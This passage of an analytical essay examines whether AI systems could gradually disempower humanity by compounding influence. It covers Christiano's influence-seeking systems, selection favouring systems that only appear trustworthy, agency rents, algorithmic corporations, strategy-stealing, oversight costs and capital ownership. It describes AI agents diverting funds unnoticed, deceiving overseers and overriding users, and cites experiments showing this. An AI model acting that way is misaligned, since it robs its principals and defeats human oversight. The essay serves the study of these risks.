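People would correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Christiano expects the corrections to eventually become too complex for people, who would then automate them with systems that also have easily measured goals. Carlier and Davidson (2020) report a historical objection from Ben Garfinkel in a footnote to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that bad measures needn't ruin a society whose members can still revise them, but it tells us less about the third stage, when people no longer can.

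Christiano's second explanation concerns systems that seek influence. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence as a means to some other goal would also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain more influence. From the score alone, developers can't distinguish it from a system that simply does what they want.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is very specific. But training gradually modifies behaviour that already works, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default. He thought it possible, but less likely,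 that it would arise almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

Experiments show that an AI agent's behaviour can depart from what its user wants. In a comment on the economist Robin Hanson's post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Phelps and Ranson summarise their 2023 study, in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were working for in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) cites later work in which language-model agents with misaligned objectives disclosed information selectively and deceived their overseers. These experiments don't show agents accumulating resources over long periods for a stable purpose, which compounding requires.

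### Selection among AI systems

Even if few systems sought influence at first, selection might make such systems more common. Hendrycks bases this argument on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems arguably meet all three, because companies adapt them for different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

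Developers can copy AI systems exactly, which answers part of Blume and Easley's worry about inheritance in markets. Hendrycks points out that AI generations can be very short, so selection could do in a year what takes thousands of years in nature.

He argues that selection will favour "selfish" systems, whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking the law. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be useful and nobody would notice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also calls AI systems selfish when they obediently help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control.

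The argument shows that some systems will spread more than others, but a system can spread without holding influence. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Google Chrome spread so successfully that its rivals now imitate it, yet the resulting influence belongs to Google, not Chrome. A purchasing system could likewise end up in every furniture company in the world because it was cheap and obedient, without holding any influence itself. The fourth stage would require selection to favour systems that also keep some of what they gain.

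People also do much of the selecting, and they don't want systems that steal from them. Hendrycks answers that a product can spread by only appearing useful. *What failure looks like* makes the same argument about attempts to reward trustworthy systems. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system that wants influence. Competition for users therefore helps only if people, or monitoring systems they can trust, can tell which systems are useful and trustworthy and which only appear to be.

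### Do agents' gains stay small?

In economics, *agency rents* are the extra gains an agent earns because its employer can't see everything it knows and does. For example, a human purchasing manager who takes long lunches unnoticed is collecting a small agency rent. Whether AI systems could accumulate influence depends partly on how large their agency rents would be.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that Christiano's story conflicts with a large economic literature. He thinks it plausible that rents, meaning what people lose to imperfect agents, grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI systems double what people achieve, people lose about twice as much in rents but still come out ahead. Economists have identified many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy information about results, but they haven't found that smarter agents cause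 more trouble, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are typically modest.

Hanson also draws the opposite lesson from a version of Cotra's story in which a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, needs agents to manage a kingdom. He thinks it's far from obvious that the child would do worse on average if the candidates became more capable, and suspects the child would do better. But a real child monarch might have courts and rival advisers who would profit from exposing a thief, while Cotra's heir has no adult allies. Stuart Armstrong thinks Hanson's argument depends entirely on such protections. His reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, argues that human agents already betray their employers whenever they can get away with it, and that no one can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI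 agents.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems would earn ordinary rents, and the main loss would come later, once those rents had given the systems more total influence over the future than people had. Humanity might even be richer than before. Christiano said that "Agency rents are what makes the AI rich" and that computers wouldn't become rich merely by being superhuman. Hanson agreed that most of the wealth AI generates could go to its owners, just as most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners.

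The furniture company shows how both men could be right. Suppose its reserves earn 8% a year, but each year the system diverts 1% of them into investments for its own ends, which also earn 8%, so the company's reserves still grow 7% a year. With continuous compounding, the diverted fund makes up 26% of the combined money after 30 years, half after 69 years and 99% after about 460. When the fund reaches half, the company's own reserves are 128 times as large as at the start, so its owners might be very satisfied.

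The timing depends heavily on the size of the rent. If the system diverted 5% of the reserves a year, its fund would reach 99% of the total after 92 years. Recovery matters even more than the size of the rent. If the system diverts 1% a year but auditors find 5% of the diverted fund each year and return it to the company, the fund never exceeds about 17% of the total. Modest rents can therefore lead to a near-total share, but only if the system saves them and almost none of them are ever recovered.

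It is unclear whether AI systems would earn any rents. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents *will* get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect, but they changed this to *could* after Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that competing agents should bid against each other until the rents disappear. Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, which suggests that more advanced AI would earn higher rents. But copying an AI system is much easier than training another human worker, so competition between systems might be fierce. AI systems probably won't receive wages, though Carlier and Davidson suggest they could collect rents in other forms, such as extra computing power to use for their own purposes. A system that its owner switches off after each task would find it hard to carry anything over to the next.

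The existing literature can't settle the matter, because its results depend heavily on the details of each model. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively but found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent, the case that matters most here. Most models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson defend this assumption by arguing that people would promptly notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using them. That seems right for the first two stages, but by the third, the company may not notice that it can't enforce its contracts, and it can't easily stop using the systems.

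### Companies that AI systems run

An AI system that diverts money has to hide it or put it in somebody else's name. Existing law makes it hard for AI systems to run companies openly. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The proposal is mainly meant to provide accountability. When a large group of AI agents causes harm, it may be impossible to tell which one did it, but an A-corp would have an identifiable human owner and assets that a court could seize.

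The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the A-corp's without it. The manager could give other systems limited permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. If the furniture company set up an A-corp for its purchasing, the A-corp would own the timber contracts and perhaps the reserves. The furniture company would itself need human owners whom the law could identify.

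This arrangement formally leaves the influence with people. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked an AI manager's private goals could take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. But the owner of a successful one, they add, might rationally prefer to pay the AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the assets for its own goals. That would weaken Grace's point about wages. Even if no AI system deceived anyone, it would also open a route that Hanson accepts, in which AI systems save what they are paid and eventually control most capital between them.

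Selection among A-corps might not protect the owners either. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps whose AI managers have conflicting goals to waste their money and fail, while those with coherent goals survive. They also expect the surviving A-corps' goals generally to match those of their senior AI managers. This would help courts, because an organisation with stable goals responds predictably to fines. But an A-corp that reinvested everything for its manager's ends could be just as coherent as one that paid large dividends, and fines for breaking the law would not deter it from growing.

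The authors' first response to the concern about gradual disempowerment is that, without A-corps, the returns from automating human work may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps with less economic damage than taxing people causes, since AI systems may have no interest in leisure. People would also keep the vote, and could ban A-corps from critical sectors or limit each one's size according to its record of trustworthiness.

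The point about taxes is the strongest, because a government can tax a registered company much more easily than a hidden fund. The comparison with a few rich companies is a weaker reply to the compounding argument, because that argument concerns humanity's total influence, not how people divide it. The vote protects people only if their political power survives while their economic power shrinks, which is part of the dispute.

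A-corps remain a proposal. The nearest precedents cited are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee recognising organisations that make decisions through software, and these laws show only that lawmakers can accept the general idea.

### Where alignment breaks the chain

If every powerful AI system pursued what the people it worked for intended, delegation could reach the third stage but not the fourth. Christiano says that even his optimistic scenarios include a point at which AI systems acting together could take over, but in those scenarios people wait to reach it until they have good reason to be confident that the systems won't try. Humanity would depend on AI systems much as the furniture company depends on its purchasing system, but their influence would still serve human ends.

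Alignment might not have to be perfect. Grace points out that people's values differ too, so a future shaped by an AI with slightly different values might be no worse for someone than one shaped by other people. Many systems may also have goals too short-term to make accumulating influence worthwhile, like the trading system whose only goal was to advise on one trade. A purchasing system whose only goal is to lower this month's timber bill would have little use for a fund that pays off in 30 years.

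Christiano presents both processes in *What failure looks like* as consequences of failing to align AI systems with people's intentions, so successful alignment would prevent them. Hendrycks thinks it wouldn't be enough for some developers to succeed, because if others built less scrupulous systems, those would outcompete the well-behaved ones. On this view, an aligned purchasing system protects the company that uses it but doesn't stop a rival from using an unaligned one, and the rival may grow faster because its system cheats.

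How much this matters depends on how much faster influence grows when the systems holding it are unscrupulous. Suppose influence that serves people grows 12% a year and influence held by unscrupulous systems grows 13%. Starting with 1% of all influence, the unscrupulous systems would need about 920 years to reach 99%, and a court that returned half their holdings to people early on would delay them by about 70 years. If cheating added 10 percentage points a year instead of one, they would need 92 years, and the same ruling would delay them by seven.

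## If people own the AI systems, why would human influence grow more slowly?

When an AI system works for its owner, the owner gets the proceeds. If the furniture company's purchasing system earns 13% a year on the reserves, and the shareholders can withdraw the money whenever they like, the shareholders' influence also grows 13% a year. AI systems that people own and that do what those people want therefore create no growth gap between AI and humanity, however fast they grow.

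The best objection to the compounding argument is that people would have powerful AI systems of their own, so their influence could grow just as fast. Defenders can reply that AI systems will hold some influence anyway, because some will be unaligned or will keep small rents that nobody recovers. That would give AI systems a starting share, but it wouldn't explain why their influence would grow faster than people's.

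### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano makes the objection precise. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People can then expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future if, for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape that future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

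The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could steal it and an extra mark on the board never hurts.

Christiano credits the AI researcher Jessica Taylor with the argument that leads from the assumption to the 99%. If humanity is divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, there are 100 equal parties, and every human group can do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each party should expect 1% of the final influence, so the human groups should expect 99% between them. This is an average over possible outcomes. For example, if one party were certain to win everything, people would have a 99% chance of keeping all their influence and a 1% chance of losing it.

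The assumption is most plausible for money. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits to its owner. Copying a strategy also tends to favour the larger side. If unaligned systems gain by doing business mainly with each other, people can do the same with far more potential partners.

Christiano's 2014 model implied that shares stay fixed when everyone invests equally well. The later post discusses whether people could invest as well as an unaligned AI, and most of it describes ways they might not.

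### When people can't copy the strategy

Christiano thinks the most important failure is that alignment might be hard. If the only very capable AI systems developers could build were ones that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building them would help only people who wanted paperclips. Everyone else would have to use weaker systems or watch the capable ones closely, and either would slow the growth of their influence.

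People also care about many things besides influence over the distant future. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on shaping the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. Scruples could also slow the growth of human influence. A company that refuses to bribe officials may grow more slowly than one that bribes them, unless the honest majority can get the briber shut down.

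Some of the other failures would waste or misdirect the influence people had gained rather than slow its growth. A sixteenth-century noble with detailed wishes for the twenty-first century had no good way to ensure that his descendants would carry them out. Christiano worries less about this because he is inclined to let later generations have their way. Institutions can develop agendas of their own, as when a hospital group puts its rankings ahead of its patients. And if an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI by persuading the owner. Owners could protect themselves by rarely talking to anyone, but few would accept that.

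Force could make investment skill irrelevant. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't make the same threat back, since machines don't catch diseases. People might threaten its power supply instead. A small minority might threaten to wreck the world unless it received half of everything. The majority would gain little by copying that threat, because it already has more than half and would lose the most if anyone carried the threat out.

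How much these failures reduce people's share of influence depends heavily on whether they slow human growth temporarily or permanently. Suppose AI-held influence doubles every year, while people spend a whole year making their own systems trustworthy and don't grow at all. The ratio of human to AI influence falls from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1, which leaves people with 98% of all influence. If they then match the AI systems' growth, they keep that 98%. Even three years without growth would leave them with about 93%. But if human influence permanently grew just one percentage point a year more slowly than AI influence, people's share would eventually fall to 1%, although that would take about 920 years.

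It therefore matters less whether alignment slows people down at first than whether it keeps slowing them down. (A race that the first party to finish wins outright would be an exception, because then even a short delay could be fatal.)

Christiano treats the AI's greater concern for the future as a one-time advantage. He is right if people set aside a tenth of their resources once and then reinvest that tenth as fully as the AI reinvests its own, because the ratio of that tenth to the AI's resources stays at 9.9 to 1. But if people keep spending from their whole fortune every year, they reinvest a smaller share than the AI does each year, and their share of total resources keeps falling.

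### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments under the post, Wei Dai first objected to the word "assumption" because it made the claim sound like something to take for granted. He thought the claim was a goal. In his view, it was a sensible goal only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want and the claim wasn't too hard to make true. Otherwise, he thought, people might do better to persuade governments to stop unaligned AI from arising. Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

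Dai also found the point about a one-time advantage "too glib". People might later wish they had given the long term more weight, he argued, and by then the advantage could already have lost them much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, especially that they might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He said this probably belonged on his list. It would be worse than spending the resources, because it would add directly to the AI-held share.

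Dai's most serious objection concerned corrigible AI, meaning AI that defers to its users and lets them correct it. Such a system would presumably go along with its user's mistakes. It would then do worse than a system that understood the user's goals and planned for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned systems could exploit those mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, and it's unclear how anyone could copy a strategy they don't understand.

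Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to supply the strategy. The user could tell the AI to make money while leaving them in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because those are said to be profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using narrow preferences to argue that such an AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete.

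According to Christiano, the narrow examples described steps in training. The AI that people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgements about which resources were worth having would reflect everything that unaligned systems knew. It would also serve what users would want after idealised reflection, not just what they asked for. Another commenter was still confused and listed six ways a preference could count as short-term or long-term.

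If the training worked as Christiano hoped, it would answer Dai's objection. But the objection shows that people need more than legal ownership of capable AI systems to keep pace. The systems also have to use strategies their owners can't understand while leaving the owners in charge, and Christiano didn't claim that anyone had built such a system.

### What spending and oversight cost

Even if alignment succeeds well enough that people's AI systems earn the same return as unaligned ones, people could still fall behind because they spend some of their wealth. If they consume 5% of it each year and spend another 3% on checking and correcting their AI systems, while AI-held wealth has neither cost, their wealth would grow 8 percentage points a year more slowly. People who start with 99% of all wealth would have 50% after about 57 years and 1% after about 115.

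People wouldn't necessarily feel poorer. If everyone earns 10% a year, people have about ten times their starting wealth by the time their share falls to 1%.

The table shows how much depends on the kind of spending. In each row, people start with 99% of all wealth.

| What people spend each year | Growth gap | Years until people have 50% | Years until people have 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of their wealth on consumption | 5 points | 92 | 184 |
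| 3% of their wealth on oversight | 3 points | 153 | 306 |
| Both | 8 points | 57 | 115 |
| A fixed sum, equal to 8% of their starting wealth | 8 points at first, then shrinking towards zero | Never | Never |

The last row assumes a return of 10% a year. The amount people spend stays fixed while their wealth grows, so it takes up a shrinking fraction of that wealth, and their share levels off at about 95%. To lose nearly everything this way, people would have to keep raising their spending as they got richer.

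Trammell and his co-author, Dwarkesh Patel, cite evidence that rich people have generally saved a larger fraction of their income than poor people. If people saved a larger fraction as everyone became richer, consumption would contribute less to the gap between the growth of human and AI influence. People can eat only so much, but there is no obvious limit on how much they could spend on status or life extension.

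The cost of oversight is harder to predict. A company with 1,000 times as many AI agents has 1,000 times as much activity to check, so the cost could easily grow as fast as its wealth, though better monitoring tools might make each check much cheaper. Unaligned systems might also have to spend money on oversight, to make sure their successors serve their goals. If AI systems spent 2% of their wealth a year on this and people spent 3%, oversight would add one percentage point to the gap in growth rates, instead of the three it would add if only people paid for it.

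People's wealth also grows at different rates. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belongs to owners who spend almost nothing on themselves and whose AI systems need no costly oversight, so their wealth grows as fast as AI-held wealth. Everyone else's wealth grows 8 percentage points a year more slowly. Humanity's share still never drops below about 91%, because the frugal owners started with 9.9 units against the AI systems' 1. A few such owners could therefore prevent humanity's near-total disempowerment, at least in wealth, without helping anyone else.

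If even the frugal owners had to spend 3% of their wealth a year on oversight too, the human share would still fall to half after about 80 years and to 1% after about 230. People can decide to consume less, but cutting oversight is dangerous unless their AI systems are already trustworthy.

### Would owning capital keep people in charge?

These examples assume that people can invest in whatever is growing and collect the returns. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues against this by comparing humanity to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. When factories and railways began to need huge investments, the aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled politics. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players at best, even in many countries that industrialised peacefully.

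Millidge gives several reasons for the aristocracy's decline that could also apply to people who own AI. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and owning a lot of land didn't guarantee owning factories. Aristocrats couldn't buy a share of everything, since much of the growth went to new firms, some of which started with a small loan and then financed their own expansion. Even today, an index fund mostly holds established companies, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

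AI could make this problem worse because its hardware becomes obsolete quickly. Economists used to assume that capital loses 5% to 10% of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30% for the processors that run AI systems. At that rate, an owner who stopped reinvesting would have less than 3% of the original value after ten years. Someone who owns most of the world's AI hardware would therefore have to keep making good decisions about what to buy next.

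Millidge also argues that owners can't collect all the value their capital creates. A medieval landlord knew roughly what each field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Independent AI agents could similarly keep some of what they produced with human-owned capital, because the owners wouldn't know how much to charge them.

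Even a small leak would compound, as it does when the furniture company's system diverts 1% of the reserves each year, unless people recovered enough of what they lost. Millidge thinks that in practice established owners probably capture less than half of the total value. If they lost half their share to AI newcomers in every round of investment, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. (In the spending example, by contrast, the gap is the same whether everyone earns 10% a year or 100%.)

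When readers discussed Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong, one objected to its historical comparison, saying that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. One estimated that nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, far more than the share who live off inherited land now. Nobody gave figures for how a typical noble family's fortune changed, so it's hard to say how much the aristocrats lost by investing badly and how much to revolutions and land reform.

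The Industrial Revolution shows that existing owners can lose their position, but the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, so all the capital stayed in human hands. For AI systems to displace humans in the same way, they would have to keep the wealth they gained.

Trammell and Patel expect the opposite. They argue that wealth has changed hands in the past partly because founders and early employees kept much of the value of new firms. They expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They disagree with Millidge largely about whether anyone will own the AIs that found new firms.

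According to one of the replies to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, alignment matters so much here because, if people could align AI systems without making them less competitive, they would be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with a share of the industrialists and workers equal to their share of capital, all working to make those aristocrats richer. Value might still move from one owner to another, but a well-informed AI founder would pass the profits on to some person.

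Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that pursue long-term goals independently of human instruction, and thinks people could avoid most of the danger by preventing autonomous AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves. He expects such agents to come mainly from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms giving their systems a little more autonomy each year. A LessWrong reader disagreed about the incentives, arguing that agents, like employees, are worth more if they can work towards long-term goals.

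Legal ownership might give people little control. Millidge points out that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. If AI managers widened that knowledge gap enough, people could pass the point of no return while they still legally owned everything. The furniture company's owners would be in this position if they could no longer judge or replace their purchasing system and it stopped serving them. A measure of AI-held influence based on ownership records would miss this change.

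### Would property rights last?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Trammell and Patel leave out the most important questions. In *Dos Capital* (2026), he lists premises they need but don't state, including that people remain the main owners of capital, that people can still control their decisions when AI systems greatly outthink them, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, even on the scale of galaxies. He says their conclusions about inequality obviously follow if all this holds, but he doesn't expect it to.

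Mowshowitz argues that AI systems will find it very difficult to do business if they can't own property, but that if they can, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to systems that somebody has told, directly or indirectly, to earn them. The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose might avoid this dilemma, because AI systems would run the companies but people would own them.

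The claim that AI systems investing for themselves would earn the best returns needs more support. Trammell and Patel expect that eventually everyone with the same budget for investment advice will get equally good advice from AI systems. A person with such advice could then earn as much as an AI system that invested for itself. For AI systems to end up with all the property, they would have to spend less than people do, or keep some of the returns they earned for people.

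Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems might coordinate to take people's property while respecting each other's, as dominant groups have often done to wealthy groups without political power. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of takeover, comparing a human property claim to a crayon note waved at the sea. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025.

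These are good reasons to doubt that owning shares would be enough to protect anyone, but they support a different argument. If AI systems could confiscate people's wealth, they wouldn't need to outgrow it first. The compounding argument is meant to work even if the law is still enforced and nobody seizes anything, so it has to show that people would lose out under those conditions.

Wages might also keep people from losing everything. Albrecht, who criticises Trammell and Patel for jumping to a world where work is worthless, describes an intermediate outcome where capital's share of income rises to perhaps 60% or 70% and then stops. People would then still earn 30% or 40% of all income from work, even if AI systems somehow acquired every machine. Their political influence might depend more on who controlled the machines, but their share of income couldn't approach zero unless human labour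 lost nearly all its value or workers' earnings went elsewhere.

### A few owners, or no people at all

If some owners keep pace with AI systems and most people don't, humanity keeps its influence, but very few people hold it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* is mainly about this outcome. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half have about 50% of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own inexpensive homes, which contribute nothing to building robots.

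If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, these inequalities would stop growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises this kind of argument from another blog, No Set Gauge. In that argument, once AI does all the work, including starting companies, no one can move up by working. Everyone also has about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and today's inequality lasts forever. This applies the strategy-stealing assumption within humanity. Equal growth would preserve each person's existing share of wealth, but by Trammell and Patel's figures, roughly 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they would have no share to preserve.

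Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, because the rich will probably save more and earn higher returns. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel write that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI, but an ordinary American can't through a retirement account.

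Millidge sees the difficulty of investing in new firms as a reason to think capital will escape from people altogether, while Trammell and Patel think it means capital will go to the people who have access. If AI systems are aligned and somebody owns them, Trammell and Patel are more likely to be right, because these private firms have human shareholders even though most people can't invest in them.

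In Bales's terms, humanity as a whole would still have influence even under a single human dictator. Evidence that AI is concentrating wealth among a few owners therefore isn't evidence that humanity is losing power. It may even count against that conclusion, since it shows that some people are capturing the gains. For someone who owns nothing, though, it may make little practical difference whether a trillionaire or an AI system decides the future.

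The two problems can also call for conflicting policies. To prevent the biggest savers from outgrowing everyone else, Trammell and Patel suggest, among other measures, requiring the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. Mowshowitz objects that spending is hard to define and that the rule would cause enormous waste. If the rule applied only to people, it could also help AI systems outgrow them. If frugal owners with a tenth of human wealth had to consume 5% of it a year and AI-held funds didn't, the owners would stop keeping pace with those funds and lose their 9.9-to-1 lead in about 46 years. Taxing AI-held funds at the same 5% and giving the money to people would more than offset this disadvantage, if governments could identify the funds.

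A small group of owners might not keep their influence for long, either. Suppose two trillionaires start out equally rich, and one spends 3% of her wealth a year on overseeing her AI systems while the other spends nothing. If they otherwise do equally well, he will be about 20 times as rich as she is after a century. If his systems are aligned, influence has shifted from her to him, but humanity as a whole has lost none. If they aren't, competition has favored the owner who was less able to notice that his wealth no longer served his interests.

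## Would a growth lead last long enough?

AI systems need a cumulative growth gap of about 9.2 to go from 1% of all influence to 99%. A lead that fades too quickly never adds up to that much. Most research on what widens or closes a lead is about countries and companies, where all the rivals are human, so only part of it applies to AI systems that hold influence of their own.

### How a small lead can widen by itself

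In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and deliberately leaves out military intervention.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead stays the same size proportionally. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could make growth superexponential. Today, a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. With AGI, it could also build more labour, which would produce the output needed to build still more. Davidson acknowledges that most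 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The economy grows at a rate of k × Y(t), so when output doubles, the growth rate doubles too. Suppose k is 0.01 and t is in years. A leader with an output of 1 starts out growing 1% a year, and a laggard with an output of 0.8 starts at 0.8% a year.

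| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 78% |
| 99 | 100 | 3.85 | 96% |

Both countries follow the same law, and the laggard is always 25 years behind. It reaches an output of 1 in year 25 and an output of 2 in year 75. That lag matters little while economies grow 1% a year, but enormously once they can double within a year.

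The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so it only applies until growth hits some limit. Whether the leader gets a near-total share depends on how fast growth becomes before that limit. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for this to happen. For example, if one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as the other. Davidson finds it plausible that labour and infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

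Superexponential trends have ended before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked later that decade and has since fallen by more than half, largely because people who became richer chose to have fewer children. Growth in the number of AI systems wouldn't slow for that reason, since investors would decide how many to build. But nobody could have found the cause of the population slowdown in the earlier population curve, and AI growth could also slow for a reason that can't be found in its past trend.

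### How rivals could keep up

Davidson argues that if trading partners' output helps each other grow, larger trading blocs outgrow smaller ones, whatever the size of the countries in them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

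Davidson thinks this is attainable. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold around the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose as much, the US would produce about 70% of world output. The US and its allies already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, though. Chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example, and a country that broke off trade might have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that if the break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If economies were doubling every year, or even every week, the country would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to end trade to get deals that preserved its lead.

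This reply assumes the damage is fairly even. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost nothing, it would have only a third of the remaining world output, and the others would start to outgrow it.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others can copy the leader's technology. Rivals can take apart the leader's products and learn from what it publishes instead of making the discoveries themselves. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades by adopting existing technologies. According to Davidson, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, even the published graph of its performance made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

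Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales.

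Copying can limit a lead without closing it. Let D be the natural logarithm of the leader's output divided by the laggard's. Suppose discoveries would make D grow by g a year, but copying removes a fraction c of D each year. Then

rate of change of D = g − cD

and D levels off at g/c. If discoveries are worth 10 percentage points of growth a year and copying removes 10% of D, then D levels off at 1, and the leader has about 73% of the total. If copying removes only 2%, D levels off at 5, and the leader has more than 99%. Copying has to remove about 2.2% a year to keep the leader below 99%. If discoveries were worth 100 points a year, it would have to remove about 22%.

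Only faster copying can therefore hold back a faster leader. AI could speed up copying by helping rivals work out how a product was made, and they would start with clues that the inventor lacked. But if only the leader had AI that good, rival engineers might spend months copying a product that became obsolete within weeks.

Davidson expects that blocking the spread of technology would take a large, coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power in a coup might attempt it, or the US and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

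Members of a winning bloc might worry that they would be the next to fall behind. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody outgrew anyone. He doubts this fear would be decisive, because an ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a country's government could stop half its economy from splitting off.

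### Space resources and a single company

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson points out that expanding into space wouldn't necessarily change anyone's share, since a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources there. Its share would rise if getting there first let it claim far more, which he finds plausible but doesn't try to settle.

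Space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because of its technology, but has only 30% of the Earth's land and minerals. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries catch up and its share falls towards 30%. If it claims 90% of the solar system's energy before then, it can keep about 90% of output even after everyone has the same technology.

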